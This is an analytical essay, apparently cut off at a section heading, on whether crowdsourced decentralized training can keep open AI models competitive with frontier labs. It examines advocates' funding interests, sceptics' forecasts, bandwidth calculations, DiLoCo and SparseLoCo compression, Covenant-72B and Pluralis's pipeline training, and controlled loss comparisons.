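# Can crowdsourced computing power keep open AI competitive with the frontier labs?

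## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Crowdsourced training is an attempt to train large AI models on computing power that many separate owners supply over the internet. Most writers call it decentralized training. The owners may donate time on their machines, sell it, or earn digital tokens for it. The machines contain GPUs, graphics processors that also do the calculations for AI, and range from a PC with one gaming card to a server with eight datacenter chips. Advocates hope this approach will let open models, which anyone can download, rival those of the frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that train the most capable models.

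The startup Prime Intellect made an early statement of the case in *State-of-the-art in Decentralized Training*, published on April 23, 2024. Its closed competitors were building ever larger clusters of GPUs. To keep up, Prime Intellect wrote, open-source developers must "find ways to train on thousands of smaller, distributed GPU clusters". Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, which followed a test run in 2024, is more political in tone. Psyche is the company's network for pooled training, and it is coordinated by Solana, a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Nous wrote that the development of superintelligence "cannot be left solely in the hands of a few corporations and oligarchs", and Psyche was meant to lead "towards open-source ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

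*GPT@home* (2024), by the startup Gensyn, argues that networks that pay their contributors can gather computing power "often several orders of magnitude greater than the largest cloud training clusters". It cites as precedents Folding@home, a protein-simulation project that once drew on 2 million volunteer devices, and Bitcoin, which pays strangers to run enormous numbers of machines. The investor Jake Brukhman makes the most confident recent version of the argument in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (July 27, 2026): "The question is no longer whether the gap will close, but when". He supports this with growth rates from the research group Epoch AI but leaves out Epoch AI's own conclusion, which is much less favourable.

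All four have money at stake. Prime Intellect's post advertised its computing platform and announced a $5.5 million funding round. The investment firm CoinFund co-led the round, as Fortune (2024) reported the same day. In July 2026 Prime Intellect raised another $130 million. Nous raised $50 million in April 2025, almost all of it from the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm, in a deal that valued its tokens at $1 billion (Schwartz, 2025, *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*). By July 2026 it was negotiating for at least $75 million more (The Block, 2026, *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M*). Gensyn says in its text that it is building the kind of network it recommends.

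Brukhman's interest is the easiest to miss, because the article reads as industry commentary. Brukhman founded and runs CoinFund. A note under the article discloses that the firm holds investments in the field but does not list them. Those named in CoinDesk's conference biography, *Jake Brukhman*, include Prime Intellect, Gensyn and Pluralis Research, a startup that works on splitting one model among many small machines. So Brukhman's confidence in those companies is not an independent assessment.

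### Three claims in one

The modest claim in these statements is that a crowd can train a useful open model at all. In April 2024 even this was a forecast, and Prime Intellect admitted that nobody had yet trained a state-of-the-art model with such methods. A finished model that people have some reason to use would establish the claim.

The claim that a crowd can keep pace with the frontier is far stronger. Nous's co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz that the company wanted "to create and serve the world's best AI". *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), by Pluralis's founder, Alexander Long, gave the fullest argument for the claim. Long argued that companies can only gather as much computing power as they can buy and house, while a protocol that pays contributors has no such limit. Bitcoin mining already draws far more electricity than any company's AI cluster did in 2024. If more computing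 power goes on producing better models, Long concluded, pooled training "will also produce the best models". The reasoning is valid within limits, but its weak point is the comparison with Bitcoin. Long had to compare electricity use because mining involves none of the arithmetic that training needs. Bitcoin is evidence that a protocol can pay people to buy and run machines, but weaker evidence that they would buy machines suited to training.

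The political claim is that pooled training would make AI less centralized. Nous puts this claim first, and Long's stated goal is a "publicly owned" competitor to an "emerging oligopoly". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier lab Anthropic, made a similar claim in the newsletter Import AI (2025). He wrote that improvements in distributed training make it more likely that "federations of companies and organizations" will define frontier AI, rather than a few owners of very large datacenters.

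Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. A crowd might train a useful model and still fall further behind the frontier labs every year. It might match those labs using servers rented from Amazon and Microsoft, but then the same few companies would still own the hardware. Even a crowd that never came near the frontier could matter to universities or governments that don't train large models now.

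### What the sceptics predict

Sceptics make two predictions. The better known is that pooled efforts will stay behind the frontier labs. The most careful statement of this view is Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 29, 2025), which followed a review of more than 100 papers. Epoch AI judged training over the internet technically feasible even at frontier scale, but thought it "unlikely that decentralized developers will amass frontier amounts of compute this decade". (Compute means computing power.) Its scepticism is mild, since it also expects pooled runs not to trail very far behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, asked whether such a run could ever rival the compute of a frontier run and answered "Probably not". Clark, too, has an interest in the outcome, as a founder of one of the frontier labs.

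Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, was harsher. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he calls frontier training on a network of ordinary computers "almost impossible", because the internet is too slow and unreliable. (The article's author discloses having a partner at Google DeepMind.) Erdil and the later Epoch AI analysis reach similar conclusions for different reasons. A network that recruited enough machines could prove the sceptics wrong if the obstacle is supply, but recruiting more participants will not help much if the obstacle is the connections between them.

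The other prediction is that pooled efforts will depend on rented datacenter GPUs rather than the idle home machines their advocates describe. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, come closest to making this prediction. They told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own datacenters able to supply a frontier model's compute, even when the training is spread over many sites. They were considering whether governments could still monitor training, and thought they could because there are so few owners. Erdil also thought that a training run might work across several small datacenters, but would not work across a network of ordinary computers.

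Some advocates would not dispute this. Prime Intellect's 2024 post mentions small clusters and "cheap spot instances", which are spare servers that cloud companies rent out at a discount and can take back at short notice. Nous planned to admit only people with access to datacenters at first. Gensyn and Long envisioned laptops, gaming desktops and eventually phones. The word "crowd" covers both approaches, and the prediction about rented GPUs weakens only the case for personal devices. It bears on the political claim in either case, since many people may take part in a run whose hardware belongs to a few owners.

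### Why the machines in a training run must exchange data

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of making one. The computer compares the model's predictions on a batch of text with the words that actually follow, then calculates in which direction and by how much to adjust each parameter to improve the predictions. The full list of adjustments is called the gradient. The computer applies it and moves on to the next batch, repeating the process hundreds of thousands of times in a large run.

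In older volunteer projects such as SETI@home, each machine could work independently. SETI@home searched radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life, and sent each volunteer a separate piece of telescope data. A training run is harder to divide because each update starts from the result of the previous one. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs must then combine their gradients before any of them takes the next step, or the copies will no longer match.

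The gradient is as large as the model. In Prime Intellect's example of a small model with 1 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each machine has to send 2 gigabytes at every step. That takes at least 16 seconds over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and the GPUs are mostly idle in the meantime. The fastest links inside a datacenter carry up to 800 gigabits per second, which cuts the transfer time to about a fiftieth of a second.

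Large models also do not fit on one chip. Gensyn says GPT-4 needed more than 10 terabytes of memory during training. Nvidia's H100, a standard datacenter GPU of the time, holds 80 gigabytes, so GPT-4 would have needed at least 125 of them for memory alone. Engineers therefore split up the model as well as the text. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several GPUs, which then have to exchange results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different machines, and each passes its results to the next. This requires less communication than tensor parallelism, but later machines may sit idle while they wait for work.

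Most of the research behind the advocates' case is on ways to reduce this traffic. The best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each participating machine or cluster (a node) trains its own copy of the model alone for up to about 500 steps. It then sends the others only the total change in its copy, known as a pseudo-gradient, and all the nodes resume training from a combined version. The nodes communicate hundreds of times less often, but their copies drift apart between exchanges, and each node must still have enough memory for the whole model.

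Crowdsourced training also raises a problem of trust. Even in an ordinary cluster, where the operator owns every GPU, the failure of one can stop thousands. A crowd's machines come and go without warning, and where contributors earn money, some will be tempted to claim it for work they have not done. Organizers can keep a run whitelisted, admitting only participants they have approved, or make it permissionless, accepting anyone who meets the published technical requirements. Nous announced that Psyche would begin whitelisted and move towards permissionless. When an advocate says that "anyone" can take part, readers need to know which rule applied at the time.

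Post-training turns the raw text predictor into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights towards the better attempts. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is producing attempts, which separate machines can do with only an occasional fresh copy of the weights. This work therefore suits a scattered network much better than pre-training does, as both Nous Research and the sceptics at Transformer note. But post-training needs a model to start from. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, for instance, began as QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the crowd did not do the pre-training.

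### What a FLOP count measures

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One such operation is a FLOP. For standard language models there is a good rule of thumb. Each token (a word or piece of a word) costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its guess, and about four more when the computer works out the gradient. Hence

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

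Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, the figure Epoch AI gives for INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's first large pooled run.

FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, and people often confuse it with FLOP, the total number of operations. A network that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 100 days performs roughly 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a network half as fast can do the same work in 200 days if its members stay that long. Hardware makers quote peak speeds, but real runs fall well short of them. According to Gensyn, Meta's GPUs reached only about 38 to 43% of their peak when the company trained Llama 3.1 in a purpose-built datacenter. The combined peak speed of a million gaming cards is therefore a poor guide to what they could do together over home connections.

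A FLOP count also does not measure a model's quality. Better data or a newer training recipe produces a better model from the same number of FLOPs, while methods that reduce communication generally produce a somewhat worse one. The count for a final run leaves out the failed experiments that came before it, and frontier labs run many of these. A FLOP count is still the best single measure for comparing a pooled run with a centralized one, in which one operator controls a cluster with fast dedicated links.

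### Open, and trained by a crowd

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run them. Open source, in the strict sense, also requires releasing the training code, data and procedures, so that outsiders could in principle repeat the work. Many companies call a model open source when they have released only its weights. In *The World Is Something We Make*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2026) reserves "truly open" for models that are open source in the strict sense, and credits much of the field's past progress to the habit of sharing processes and code as well as results.

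None of these terms indicates who trained a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open models that compete closely with some of OpenAI's on quality and undercut them on price, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, but it did not train them with crowdsourced computing power. Even Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-3 on a centralized cluster before releasing it. A crowd-trained model could also be closed, since a network that splits a model's layers among its members, so that nobody holds all of them, could keep the finished weights private and sell access. Epoch AI expects larger open models from pooled training only "to the extent that decentralized networks remain associated with open weights".

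The success of open models shows that a company can give away a model close to the best. It therefore doesn't support the common argument that a crowd can make one.

Pooled training also differs from spreading a single training run over several of a company's own datacenters, which much of the press calls by the same name. Large companies have begun to do this largely because no one site can supply enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes it from community training, which runs over the internet with no central point of control. Both use some of the same algorithms, such as DiLoCo, but a company can lay fibre between its own sites and doesn't have to worry about strangers taking part in the run.

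### What "competitive" could mean

The most demanding sense of "competitive" is equal capability, meaning that the best crowd-trained model does what the best frontier model does, at about the same time. For each new generation, a pool would need at least as much compute as the largest frontier runs, plus enough to make up for any efficiency its methods lose. It would also need comparable data and post-training. Long thinks this is the only sense that counts commercially, because users can switch easily and the better model takes the market. On that view, a high training cost hardly matters if the result is the best model available.

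Staying a fixed number of years behind the frontier takes less compute than matching it. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows by a factor *g* each year, a pool that stays *L* years behind needs 1/*g*ᴸ of the frontier's current total. Epoch AI puts recent growth at about fivefold a year, so a pool one year behind needs a fifth of the frontier's compute, and a pool three years behind needs less than a hundredth. Published improvements in training methods reduce the requirement further, because reproducing last year's capabilities then takes less compute. The pool's compute still has to grow as fast as the frontier's to keep the lag fixed, and faster to close the gap.

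In the loosest sense, open AI is competitive if it is good enough for most uses. Brukhman falls back on something like this sense when arguing that companies with specialized needs can do without a frontier lab. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, imagines a market in which many of the models on people's own devices come from distributed training, while proprietary models trained on vast compute run in the cloud. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen go further in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 report for the Decentralization Research Center. They find that alternatives to concentrated AI "do not depend on matching the frontier", though they count frontier-scale training among the few things that remain concentrated.

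A "good enough" standard may be easy to meet for a given task. A small model that sorts invoices correctly does not get worse when a lab releases a model that is better at mathematics. But people who do not need a frontier model can already download a company-made open model, such as DeepSeek's, for free, so they would need some reason to prefer a crowd-trained one.

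## Calculations: can a model be trained over ordinary internet links?

Epoch AI has calculated what would happen if someone trained a large model over home internet connections without adapting the method at all. Its example was DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the answer was about 5,000 years. The steps are simple:

1. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens of text in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
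2. At 32 bits per parameter, the gradient for one update comes to about 21.5 trillion bits.
3. Each machine must send a gradient and receive the combined result, so 43 trillion bits cross its connection. At 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), a typical household upload speed, this takes about 8 days.
4. Doing this 235,000 times takes a little over 5,000 years.

The estimate covers only communication and excludes the time the GPUs spend on arithmetic. On the same assumptions, a model would need to have fewer than about 600 million parameters for one exchange to take less than ten minutes. Nobody proposes to train this way, however, and researchers have found ways to reduce almost every number in the list.

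### Fewer exchanges, and fewer bits in each

The largest single reduction in communication comes from DiLoCo, in which the nodes train alone for *H* steps and then average their pseudo-gradients. They apply the average to the old shared parameters with momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' direction. Each exchange is as large as before, but there are *H* times fewer. At *H* = 500, where DiLoCo had a small loss of quality, the 5,000 years would shrink to 10.

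The nodes can also round each number more coarsely before sending it, a technique called quantization. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the data sent by a factor of 4, and going to 4 bits cuts it by a factor of 8. (Epoch AI gives the saving as two- to fourfold, which is right when starting from 16 bits.) *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) used a 4-bit format, with one bit for the sign and three for the rough size. The receiving machines added up these numbers at full precision, and the Google researchers saw no harm to models of up to a billion parameters.

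### Sending only the largest changes

Most of the numbers in a pseudo-gradient are small, so a node can send the largest few and leave out the rest. SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced, combines this step, called sparsification, with DiLoCo and 2-bit rounding. Several of its developers work at Covenant AI, a company that uses the method for pooled training. In each round, every participant, or peer, *r* does the following:

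Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β eᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ ← β eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

Then all peers make the same update:

θ ← θ − α × (1/R) Σᵣ sᵣ

θ is the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θᵣ is peer *r*'s own copy after *H* local steps, so Δᵣ is its pseudo-gradient. The peer keeps a store of changes it has not yet sent, eᵣ, which starts at zero. Top-k cuts the list of numbers into chunks of 4,096, keeps the *k* largest in each (ignoring signs) and sets the others to zero. Q rounds the kept numbers to 2 bits, and sᵣ is the message the peer sends. β, usually 0.95, sets how much of the store carries over to the next round. R is the number of peers, Σᵣ means the sum over all of them, and α sets the size of the shared step. The arrow means "becomes".

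The third line is the error feedback. Suppose one parameter needs a small change in the same direction every round, always too small to make the top *k*. Without the store, that change would never reach the other peers. With β = 0.95, the unsent changes accumulate to as much as 20 times the size of a single one, so the parameter is likely to make the top *k* eventually. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) say in *Covenant-72B* that this allows heavy compression "without information loss". That slightly overstates it, because the store shrinks by 5% a round, and after 14 rounds less than half of an unsent change remains.

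The store also replaces DiLoCo's momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues added Top-k to DiLoCo but kept the momentum, the results got much worse. They suspect that the momentum kept pushing the few parameters that Top-k had already selected.

### Covenant-72B as a worked example

Covenant-72B is a model with 72.7 billion parameters that Covenant AI and its contributors trained over the internet with SparseLoCo. The peers took 30 local steps per round and sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers. Each number needed 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the chunk, so the cost was

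64 ÷ 4,096 × 14 bits ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter.

For the whole model, this makes each message about 16 gigabits (Gbit), or 2 gigabytes. At 32 bits per parameter, the message would have been about 2,330 Gbit, or 146 times as large. Since the peers also communicated only once in 30 steps, each sent about 4,400 times less data than under the naive scheme.

Positions take up six-sevenths of this message. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough. Sarfi and colleagues report a compact code that comes close to this minimum and takes negligible time to run. But Lidin and colleagues found that such codes slowed their system down, so they kept using 12 bits per position.

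The reported times per round are 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model with less than a seventh as many parameters, the times were 38 minutes and 8.3 minutes, so the GPUs were computing 82% of the time.

The 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the same report, which are at most 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads per node. A peer uploads its message once, to cloud storage, but has to download everyone else's. The run accepted up to 20 messages per round, and 16.9 on average. The table shows how long the transfers should take if the speed limits apply to a whole peer, and if they apply to each of its eight GPUs.

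| Transfer | Limits per peer | Limits per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Upload one message (16 Gbit) | 145 s | 18 s |
| Download 19 messages (302 Gbit) | 605 s | 76 s |
| Download an average round's messages (253 Gbit) | 506 s | 63 s |

If the limits apply per peer, the upload alone takes twice the reported time. If they apply per GPU, the total is close to the reported 70 seconds, especially if peers start downloading before the last uploads finish. The report states the limits per node, so the per-GPU reading is an inference. A mix-up between megabits and megabytes would produce the same factor of eight, and these calculations can't show which explanation is right. An earlier measurement was also faster than the stated limits would suggest. Sarfi and colleagues report 12 seconds for a model of 8 billion parameters and 15 peers at the same speeds, but the downloads should have taken about 49 seconds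 if the compression was also the same.

If the limits applied to a whole peer, each round would have needed about 12 minutes of communication and utilization would have been closer to 62%, but the run would still have been possible. If the 70-second figure is right, however, each peer was downloading at around 4 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and few households have a connection that fast.

Each peer also has to download more as the number of contributors grows, about five times as much with 100 as with 20. A central server could add the messages together and send out one total, but because peers choose different parameters, a total of 20 messages could be up to 20 times as long as one of them. Sarfi and colleagues think this could be improved, for instance by merging overlapping entries along the way.

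With Covenant-72B's settings, Epoch AI's 5,000-year training run would take about 1.2 years if each peer received a single combined message no larger than the one it sent. If each peer had to download 19 separate messages at 60 Mb/s, the run would take about 12 years. More local steps per round would shorten both times.

### Training while the data travels

Overlapping communication with computation saves time without reducing the total amount of data exchanged. In ordinary DiLoCo the GPUs stop until the exchange is complete. Douillard and colleagues divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged one fragment at a time. Each node keeps training while a fragment is in transit, and a few steps later it blends the shared version with what it has learned in the meantime. With two fragments and *H* = 100, the nodes exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the second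 at steps 150, 250 and 350. This halves the peak capacity needed, and 36 fragments would reduce it to a thirty-sixth.

Together with infrequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers, this kept simulated processors busy 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s to do the same, so the combination cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. But even 1 Gbit/s is 17 times the household upload speed in Epoch AI's estimate. The bandwidth figures also come from a simulator that ignored delays inside each datacenter.

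Overlap is also of limited use when links are very slow. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested it without the division into fragments and found almost no gain in utilization at low bandwidth. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, because older updates do more harm, but a five-step delay hides little of a transfer that lasts fifty steps. Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model also broke down within about 900 steps. With large models, the same delay hides more transfer time because each step takes longer. One step of Covenant-72B took about 40 seconds, so a five-step delay could have hidden the reported 70-second transfer, but not one of 12 minutes.

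### Splitting the model between machines

None of this helps someone whose computer has too little memory for the model. Training takes about 12 bytes per parameter, by Douillard and colleagues' count: 4 for the parameter itself and 8 for two running averages that Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps for it. Covenant-72B therefore needs nearly 900 gigabytes, and DeepSeek v3 about 8 terabytes. Covenant AI expected every peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 datacenter chips. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can take part only if the organizers split up the model.

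Pluralis Research does this with pipeline parallelism. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how the company trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in seven stages, with each machine holding just one. The machines pass on activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, which here consist of 5,120 numbers for every token. For a passage of 4,096 tokens that makes

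4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits,

or more than 3 seconds on a 200 Mb/s connection. The contributors' machines typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to process a passage, so they would have spent over nine-tenths of their time waiting.

Pluralis reduced the size of the activations a hundredfold by changing the model. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer adds its output to a running total passed from layer to layer. Pluralis restricted each layer's output to mixtures of the same fixed patterns, of which there are about 51. A machine then only has to send 51 numbers per token, the amounts of each pattern, and the next machine rebuilds all 5,120 original numbers from them. In symbols, each layer's output matrix *W* has the form *Z Uᵀ*, where *U* holds the fixed patterns and training adjusts only *Z*. The transfer now takes about 0.03 seconds and loses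 no information. However, the constraint restricts the model, which would have about 12 billion parameters without it.

Several machines hold copies of each stage, and the copies' weights must stay close to each other. Agora averages the weights instead of the gradients. A gradient is useful only for the step that produced it, but weights change slowly, so an average that arrives a few steps late is still useful. Every 20 steps, the copies average a different 5% of their weights in the background, covering all of them in 400 steps. For one layer, each machine sends about 0.5 Gbit at a time instead of 10 Gbit.

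Avraham and colleagues estimate the total requirement at 113 Mb/s if the machines average weights in 16 bits and 186 Mb/s in 32 bits. Pluralis required participants to have a download speed of at least 200 Mb/s and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Good household broadband can meet that, although a connection that uploads at 60 Mb/s would fall short of the estimate. The two families of methods can also be combined. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a pipeline.

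### Does the problem get worse as models grow?

Pluralis argues that training over internet links gets easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width (the 5,120 in the example above) doubles the size of the activations but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so each machine has twice as long to send each bit. Putting more layers in each stage also helps, because it adds arithmetic but no traffic between stages.

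Epoch AI's calculation for DiLoCo-style runs gives the opposite result, because it assumes that the organizers recruit more machines as the model grows. A model with *n* times the parameters should also be trained on about *n* times the text, so it needs *n*² times the compute, and finishing in the same time takes *n*² times the computing power. The computing time between exchanges then shrinks by a factor of about *n*^0.7, while the data sent in each exchange grows by a factor of *n*. INTELLECT-1 spent about five times as long computing as communicating. On Epoch AI's assumptions, completely overlapping the two would allow a model only about 2.7 times as large, rather than five times.

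Both calculations are sound, but they hold different things fixed. Pluralis assumes that each machine keeps the same speed. With a faster GPU, a stage has less time to hide the transfer behind computation. Adding many more copies of a stage shortens each step, which leaves less time for the averaging. Very large models would also need more stages, and each extra stage adds another trip across the internet. The Pluralis result is therefore encouraging for training big models on gaming cards, provided that the training can be slow.

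### How far the answers to the sceptics hold

In 2024, Long, the founder of Pluralis, replied to the main technical objections. On bandwidth, Long cited an experiment in which researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200 Mb/s links at about half the normal speed. Pluralis has since strengthened that reply by training a model more than six times as large over similar connections.

Long answered the objection that home devices are too small by saying that one layer of Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta, takes up only about 2 gigabytes. That figure covers only the weights, and at 12 bytes per parameter, training a layer takes about 10 gigabytes. This still fits on a good gaming card, and engineers can divide a layer further if needed. Agora gets around the card's memory limit by keeping the optimizer's data in the computer's ordinary memory (RAM), so it asks contributors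 for at least 80 gigabytes of RAM, far more than most home PCs have.

Long's answer on cost is weaker. Long argues that idle time matters little when a machine is also doing other work for its owner, and that scattered machines avoid a datacenter's cooling bills. This is reasonable for donated machines, but an owner who rents out a GPU by the hour will charge for the hours it spends waiting.

Epoch AI largely agrees with the advocates on bandwidth. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it estimates that using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model 8 times as large, which means about 64 times the compute. Overlap would add another factor of 4, for a total of roughly 250 times INTELLECT-1's compute. That is well short of the thousandfold gap that Epoch AI saw between pooled runs and the frontier, and the rest of its case depends on methods that nobody had yet combined at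 scale. Covenant-72B has since strengthened that case, because its peers sent one number in 64 where Epoch AI had assumed one in four. Epoch AI concludes that "bandwidth won't limit the scale of decentralized training anytime soon". The calculations support this well for peers with datacenter GPUs and fast connections, but for home computers they support it only with pipeline parallelism, which Pluralis has so far demonstrated at 8.6 billion parameters.

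Real networks also perform worse than the formulas assume. Pluralis based its bandwidth estimate on averaging rounds of 10 seconds under ideal conditions. Once outside contributors joined, averaging in their stages took up to eight times as long, and the shared directory that machines use to find one another became 9 to 10 times slower. The connections had enough bandwidth, as calculated, but delays and the type of GPU limited the speed of the run.

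Utilization measures only how busy the GPUs are. If nodes train alone for 30 steps and then send only 2% of their results, rounded to 2 bits, they can be busy 94.5% of the time while the model still learns less from each page of text than it would on an ordinary cluster. Bandwidth calculations can't measure that loss, so researchers have to train the same model both ways and compare the results.

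## Controlled experiments: what training across the internet costs in quality and efficiency

Researchers who train the same model both on an ordinary cluster and with a pooled method usually compare the results by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%.

Nearly all the experiments come from the people who developed the methods, at Google, Covenant AI and Pluralis.

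### What drifting copies cost

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic comparison. The Google researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained each size with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 nodes, where DiLoCo exchanged results every 30 steps, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. They also trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters on at most 4 nodes, with settings predicted from the smaller models. The table gives the loss for some of the sizes.

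| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

Adding nodes to DiLoCo generally raises the loss, but less so in larger models. With 8 nodes, the loss is 3.1% higher than with ordinary training at 90 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With 2 nodes, DiLoCo does slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and up.

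In the one-node column, DiLoCo beats ordinary training at every size, even though a single node has no others to exchange results with, because it applies extra momentum every 30 steps. A frontier lab could use the same technique in its own datacenter, so this column is the fairer baseline for crowdsourced training.

These percentages look tiny, but small improvements in loss are expensive. For ordinary training, Charles and colleagues fitted the curve

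L ≈ 18.1 × N^−0.095,

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters. The amount of text grew in step with the model, so compute grew with N², and the loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.048. On that curve, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 23% more compute. Going from one node to 8 therefore costs a factor of about 1.5 at 550 million parameters and 1.36 at 2.4 billion. Four nodes cost about 1.1 at 10 billion. Epoch AI, working from the same experiments, puts the cost of going from 1 to 8 nodes at 1.5 times the compute.

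The results hold up fairly well under other conditions. When Charles and colleagues varied the number of steps between exchanges, up to 300, longer gaps raised the loss, though less in larger models. Training on up to 16 times as much text, with at most 4 nodes, left the comparison essentially unchanged, which matters because developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

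### From 8 nodes to 10,000

Epoch AI also estimated that training across 10,000 nodes would take about 6 times as much compute as a centralized run. The estimate assumes that every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, the multiplier is 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6. Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and there are good reasons to treat it as little more than a guess.

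The fitted curves were inaccurate even over a much shorter extrapolation. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of nodes, using models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Extended to 10 billion, the curves predicted that 4-node DiLoCo would beat ordinary training, but in the actual run it was 0.29% worse. The predicted losses at 10 billion parameters were also 3 to 4% too low, an error more than ten times the differences between methods. The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. One-node DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.086 or 2.103 at this size, depending on which formula the researchers used to pick its learning rate and batch size.

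The answer also depends on which formula is used. Charles and colleagues tried four, and the one that best predicted the held-out results puts the number of nodes in the exponent. It works for 1 to 8 nodes, but at 10,000 nodes the shift in the exponent would be 1,250 times as large as at 8, and the formula would give meaningless results.

The best total batch size grew only as about the cube root of the number of nodes. If this trend continued to 10,000 nodes, each node would get less than a hundredth of the text per step that it gets with 8 nodes, making its local steps much noisier. Nobody knows whether DiLoCo still works with so little text per step. The true penalty could be well above 6, or lower if it keeps shrinking as models grow.

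Organizers can partly avoid the question because a "node" in these experiments is one copy of the model, which may run on many GPUs. Covenant-72B was trained with about 17 copies at a time, each on a server with at least eight GPUs. By Epoch AI's rule, the penalty for 17 copies would be about 1.7.

### Sending less can improve the result

The evidence is more encouraging for SparseLoCo, which Covenant-72B used instead of plain DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues trained models of 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens with 8 nodes. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged results every 15 steps. The table's last column multiplies the size of one message by the number of exchanges.

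| Method | Share of numbers sent | Loss | Data sent per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 2.69 | 2,490 GB |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.76 | 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2.79 | 0.9 GB |

SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending only 3.12% of the numbers, which cut the data sent by a factor of about 890. It also beat DiLoCo, which sent every number. Sarfi and colleagues think SparseLoCo's store of unsent changes serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum. To test this, they removed the momentum from DiLoCo, which raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. When they instead let each node keep its own momentum and delete the largest quarter of the entries after each exchange, much as happens in SparseLoCo's store, the loss was 2.761.

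Covenant-72B sent 1.56% of its numbers, which falls between the two settings in the table, and waited twice as long between exchanges. The small test suggests a penalty ranging from negligible to a doubling of compute, which is too wide a range to be a useful prediction. Sarfi and colleagues report that SparseLoCo keeps its advantage over DiLoCo in models of up to 2 billion parameters, and they also tested it with up to 32 nodes. Measuring the penalty directly at 72 billion parameters would require a second, centralized run of the same size, which would roughly double the cost.

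According to Epoch AI, MuLoCo combines DiLoCo and compressed messages with Muon, a newer optimizer that replaces Adam in each node's local steps. The 1.5-fold penalty from 2025 applies to one version of DiLoCo and could soon be out of date, because so many parts of the method are still changing.

### Google DeepMind's test with failing machines

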